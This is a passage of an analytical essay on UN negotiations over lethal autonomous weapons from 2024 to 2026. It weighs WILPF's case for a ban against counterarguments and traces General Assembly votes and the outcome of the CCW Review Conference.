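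Acheson also rejected the claim that better technology could protect civilians, which the sponsors of L.43 list as a possible benefit. On 12 October Acheson quoted Mexico's view that such arguments offer only "a more efficient militarization", and added that no weapon can make war safer for civilians because weapons only make war more likely. Russia, by contrast, said autonomous weapons could outperform human operators and reduce errors. Neither offered evidence. The two claims are partly compatible, because a more accurate weapon might kill fewer civilians in each attack but also lead a government to attack more often. Total civilian deaths could then rise or fall.

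The sponsors' main argument for voluntary norms is that they can win the support of many governments. In 2025, after the Secretary-General had published the report that L.43 requested, their representative told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches. According to a United Nations transcript, the sponsors concluded that the work should proceed step by step and "not presume a fixed endpoint". The United Kingdom had made a related argument about space the year before, maintaining that political commitments and binding law are complementary, as reported in the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*.

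In 2024 several military powers that had abstained on L.77 supported this approach. The main addition in 2025 was a proposal for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, one day more than L.77 had provided for in New York. But the United States, by then under a new administration, no longer supported the approach, even though it relied on voluntary norms and set no fixed endpoint.

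## The case for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and the case against

WILPF wants binding law rather than voluntary norms. Acheson explained why in WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which asks for a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons. WILPF (2025) repeated the demand in a statement to the New York consultations that L.77 set up. Its argument combines a moral claim about machines and killing with predictions about how governments would use the weapons.

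### Leaving killing to machines

WILPF's moral objection is that a machine has no conscience. A soldier ordered to commit a massacre might refuse, but an autonomous weapon, WILPF wrote, would be "stripped of empathy, conscience, emotion, judgement" and would carry out its program even if that meant killing everyone in a city.

Opponents can answer that emotion also causes atrocities. Frightened soldiers shoot too early and angry ones take revenge. A machine does neither, and it can hold its fire even when that risks its destruction, because no crew would die with it. If it also identified targets more reliably than people do, as Russia suggested in its explanation of vote on L.77, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

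Some supporters of autonomous weapons say they would be better than soldiers because they would not rape. WILPF points out that states and armed groups order sexual violence, and could program a machine to commit it. This is a good answer to the claim that machines are safer by nature. But it also moves the blame from the machine to the government behind it, and a government prepared to order atrocities is unlikely to respect a treaty.

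Another version of the moral argument applies however well the weapons perform. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School argued in Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025) that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because they cannot understand the value of a life and reduce people to data points. A critic of this argument could point out that an artillery shell cannot understand the value of a life either, although a person chooses where to fire it. An anti-personnel mine is a closer comparison, because nobody aims it at a particular victim. Most states have banned these mines, but mainly because they keep injuring civilians long after a war ends.

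### Easier wars, and use by police

WILPF expects autonomous weapons to make war more likely, because governments will see them as cheap and low-risk and will send them where they would not have sent soldiers. In its submission, WILPF compares them with armed drones, whose operators face no immediate retaliation. It also thinks that rich countries will test and use the weapons on poorer ones, and that police will use them against protesters and migrants at home.

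Much of this applies to any weapon that keeps its user out of reach, including artillery and piloted drones, so it is not specific to autonomy. A small country might also use cheap autonomous weapons to deter a larger neighbour, which would make war less likely. Ukraine and the Baltic states, which border Russia and abstained on L.77, have an obvious reason to consider this. Autonomy does remove one limit, the need for a person to fly each drone. WILPF could have built a stronger argument on that point but does not mention it in the submission.

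There is little experience to test either prediction against. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross describes the weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast. Campaigners were more cautious in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), saying drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a wide scale.

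The argument about policing is stronger. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Docherty argued that a machine could not defuse a situation by talking to someone, and would have difficulty distinguishing dangerous protesters from the rest. Soldiers in combat have no general duty to try persuasion first. But the Geneva talks centre on armed conflict, so a treaty negotiated there would probably not cover police use. WILPF would need another forum or a separate agreement for this part of its case.

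### People as sensor data

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a description of a target. WILPF argues that designers build bias into that description when they choose labels, thresholds and training data. Its examples come from civilian technology, such as facial recognition that works poorly on people of colour and software that rated a woman of colour more likely to reoffend than a white woman. WILPF is also concerned about men, because armed forces often count men of military age as militants and a weapon could apply the same assumption automatically.

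Both WILPF documents cite press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generates lists of people to target. According to those reports, the people checking the lists spent a few seconds on each name and confirmed only that the target was male.

Software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender, is not an autonomous weapon. Many weapons that meet the Red Cross definition of one attack vehicles, radars or incoming missiles, so bias about race or sex matters much less. Defenders of the technology can add that engineers may find it easier to measure and correct errors in software than prejudice in soldiers.

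WILPF responds that a few seconds of checking is hardly control, and that removing the person altogether would make things worse. The first point is convincing, but it supports a rule about the quality of human control more than a ban that applies only when no human takes part.

The point about vehicles and missiles suggests a narrower ban on weapons that target people. Varella (2025), in *To Live Long and Prosper, We Must Ban Autonomous Weapons*, a Reaching Critical Will editorial, reported that the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots, Mexico and the Holy See had asked the Geneva group to consider one. The ICRC said such a ban would give armed forces and developers a clear rule. Stop Killer Robots said nobody could build software that accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians. That claim may be too strong, given how quickly software is improving, but recognising a uniform or a rifle is the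 easier part of the task. A fighter may be trying to surrender, and a civilian may carry a rifle for protection, so the lawful decision often depends on intentions that a sensor cannot detect directly.

### Whether existing law is enough

Several governments told the Secretary-General that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A weapon that cannot meet these rules is already illegal, as L.77 reaffirmed. On this view, a new treaty would at best repeat existing law, and a badly drafted definition could outlaw useful defences. Guterres's proposed prohibition is open to the criticism that it repeats existing law, since it covers only systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and using those is already unlawful.

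WILPF's submission does not answer this directly or identify a specific gap in the law. In its 2025 statement, WILPF said only that it would be hard to hold the companies and governments involved to account. Docherty was more specific. She argued that a court may be unable to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine the operator could not understand, and that victims who sue the machine's programmers also face legal obstacles.

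That argument fits poorly with WILPF's description of a weapon that does exactly what it was programmed to do. If the weapon follows its instructions, the person who gave them is responsible. There is an accountability gap only when the weapon behaves unpredictably, so the gap is a stronger reason to ban unpredictable systems than to ban the rest.

A better reply is that general rules leave practical questions open. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not specify how large an area a weapon may search alone, or for how long. Guterres reported widespread concern that the weapons "may strain or even erode existing legal frameworks", according to the Arms Control Association. States have also added specific rules to general ones before. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the CCW has five protocols on particular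 kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers. Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers even though humanitarian law already applied to lasers.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Even a well-drafted treaty might bind only countries that had no plans to build the weapons. Countries that joined could also leave when they felt threatened and most wanted the weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia.

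In the briefing book for delegates, Acheson set out a strategy for the majority to go ahead without the military powers, which Reaching Critical Will considers better than waiting for them. Varella named Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States as states that had consistently blocked negotiations, and accused some of them of using procedural arguments to stall debate.

The submission also proposes measures that do not depend on those governments, asking engineers and researchers to pledge never to work on autonomous weapons, and banks and pension funds not to invest in them. A treaty could support these measures by making the work illegal in countries where some suppliers and investors are based. It would do much less to restrain a government that designs, pays for and builds the weapons itself, and WILPF does not fully answer this objection.

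### A wider ban, or the same treaty in fewer words

In its 2024 submission, WILPF calls for a prohibition and does not mention regulation. Guterres, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots all favour the two-tier approach of prohibition and regulation. Stop Killer Robots asked for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* on military AI. If WILPF's wording is taken literally, it wants a much wider ban than its allies do.

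The definition of an autonomous weapon determines how much more a total ban would prohibit than a two-tier treaty. Under the ICRC's definition, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is an autonomous weapon, so a total ban would outlaw it. A two-tier treaty could let navies keep it under rules about where and when they switch it on.

The submission does not define autonomous weapons, but in 2025 WILPF described them as operating "without meaningful human control". By that standard, the gun may not count as one if the crew decides when it is active, watches what it fires at and can stop it. A ban on weapons that fit this description would then be close to the first tier of the other proposals. WILPF also asked that the treaty ensure "meaningful human control over the use of force", which would achieve much of what the second tier would.

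So WILPF is mostly describing the same treaty in fewer words. It delivered the statement as a member of Stop Killer Robots, whose *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asked for a treaty that secures meaningful human control and rejects automated killing. Two days after the WILPF statement, Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) described growing agreement on a treaty that "prohibits, restricts, and regulates" the weapons, and did not object to it. Some doubt remains because neither the WILPF statement nor the Reaching Critical Will article specifies which systems would stay legal. A government would want to know that before signing, particularly since WILPF also asked for a moratorium on development in the meantime.

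WILPF's aims go far beyond the treaty. In *WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Acheson (2025) stated that WILPF opposes all military use of AI, which would cover much of the software that L.43 deals with. The 2024 submission also calls for dismantling "the structures of state violence as a whole". A critic could accurately say that WILPF wants to end all military AI, but the treaty it has asked states to negotiate would not do that.

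### Did the consultations build momentum?

In November 2024 Acheson predicted that the New York talks would draw more delegations and build momentum for a prohibition. The prediction about attendance came true. Reaching Critical Will counted at least 96 states, about half the UN's membership, at the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, which covered humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions. It reported that most of them strongly supported a binding instrument, and that several speakers wanted an outright ban on weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. This account of the mood comes from a campaigner, but the attendance figure is easier to check, and Stop Killer Robots gives the same one.

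#### The General Assembly in 2025 and 2026

Austria's later resolutions asked for more than L.77 had. In the First Committee they fared as follows:

| Year and draft | Main request | Yes | No | Abstain | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, L.77 | Two days of talks in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| 2025, L.41 | Work towards completing the elements of an instrument | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
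| 2026, L.37 | Move to negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% |

The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not launch negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the 2026 draft called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Support as a share of votes hardly moved over the three years, but governments voted for a stronger request each time, which is better evidence of momentum than the number of yes votes.

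The word "instrument" can mean either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so the 163 yes votes in 2026 were not necessarily all votes for a ban.

Opposition also hardened. The United States voted for L.77 in 2024. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia were the only governments to ask for votes on L.41, and on 29 October 2026 the United States voted against L.37. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no; Israel had abstained in 2024. The United States made a similar reversal in 2025, when it opposed the successor to L.43. Klare quotes its delegation's reason, a warning against "centralized control over a critical technology".

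#### Geneva and the Review Conference

Support for negotiations also grew in the Geneva group. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, known as the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, March 2026* (2026) reports that the number of states backing negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined the call. By the group's last session under its mandate, which ended on 4 September, 76 states supported negotiations.

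The group adopted its final report by consensus. It had agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations transcript. Many campaigners had expected less from a body they accused of making no progress, but the phrase left it to the CCW's Review Conference in November to settle the main question of whether the instrument would be binding.

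Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold noted that Russia and the United States preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker mandate than either proposal. ABC News reported that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons, according to a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*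 (Ziegler, 2026). Both descriptions fit, because governments can now work on a text but have not agreed that it will be a treaty. Guterres's 2026 deadline will pass without one.

Acheson's prediction was therefore partly right. More governments backed negotiations, but the Geneva process has produced no prohibition and no promise to negotiate one.

### Why the counts of supporters differ

Stop Killer Robots counted 124 supporters of a binding instrument in 2024, but only 76 states backed negotiations in Geneva in September 2026. The 124 were states that favoured negotiating a treaty as a matter of policy. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), for example, lists Argentina as a supporter of negotiations, but that entry does not commit Argentina to a date, forum or draft. The 76 supported a specific next step in a particular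 body, which is harder to agree to, so the gap does not mean that 48 governments changed their minds.

The same campaign's count of 47 in 2024 was lower still, probably because it included only governments that had written to the Secretary-General. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* in November 2026, halfway through the Review Conference. Those 98 states supported a binding instrument, whereas the 76 counted two months earlier supported negotiations on the basis of one draft, so the increase does not show that 22 governments changed their position. The most useful comparison is between the 42 states of September 2025 and the 70 or more of March 2026, since both groups wanted negotiations based on the rolling text.

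The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so neither 42 nor 98 supporters could adopt a treaty mandate over another party's objection.

### What L.77 caused

L.77 directly caused the New York consultations, which would not have taken place in that form without it. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) described them as the first talks there to include all states. It is reasonable to credit L.77 with the wider attendance too.

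The progress in Geneva is much harder to attribute to L.77. The CCW's parties set the group's mandate in 2023, including the task of reporting to the 2026 Review Conference, so that timetable would have existed without the resolution. States outside the convention also had other ways to follow the work. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the group's chair explained changes to the rolling text at an online meeting for observers in January 2026.

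The African states that joined the call in March 2026 are the most likely to have been influenced by the New York talks. But West African governments had already called for binding rules in April 2024, six months before Austria submitted L.77. The talks may have helped some of them prepare or coordinate. To show that, someone would have to compare the states that spoke in New York with those that later joined the call in Geneva, and find governments that had taken no position before May 2025.
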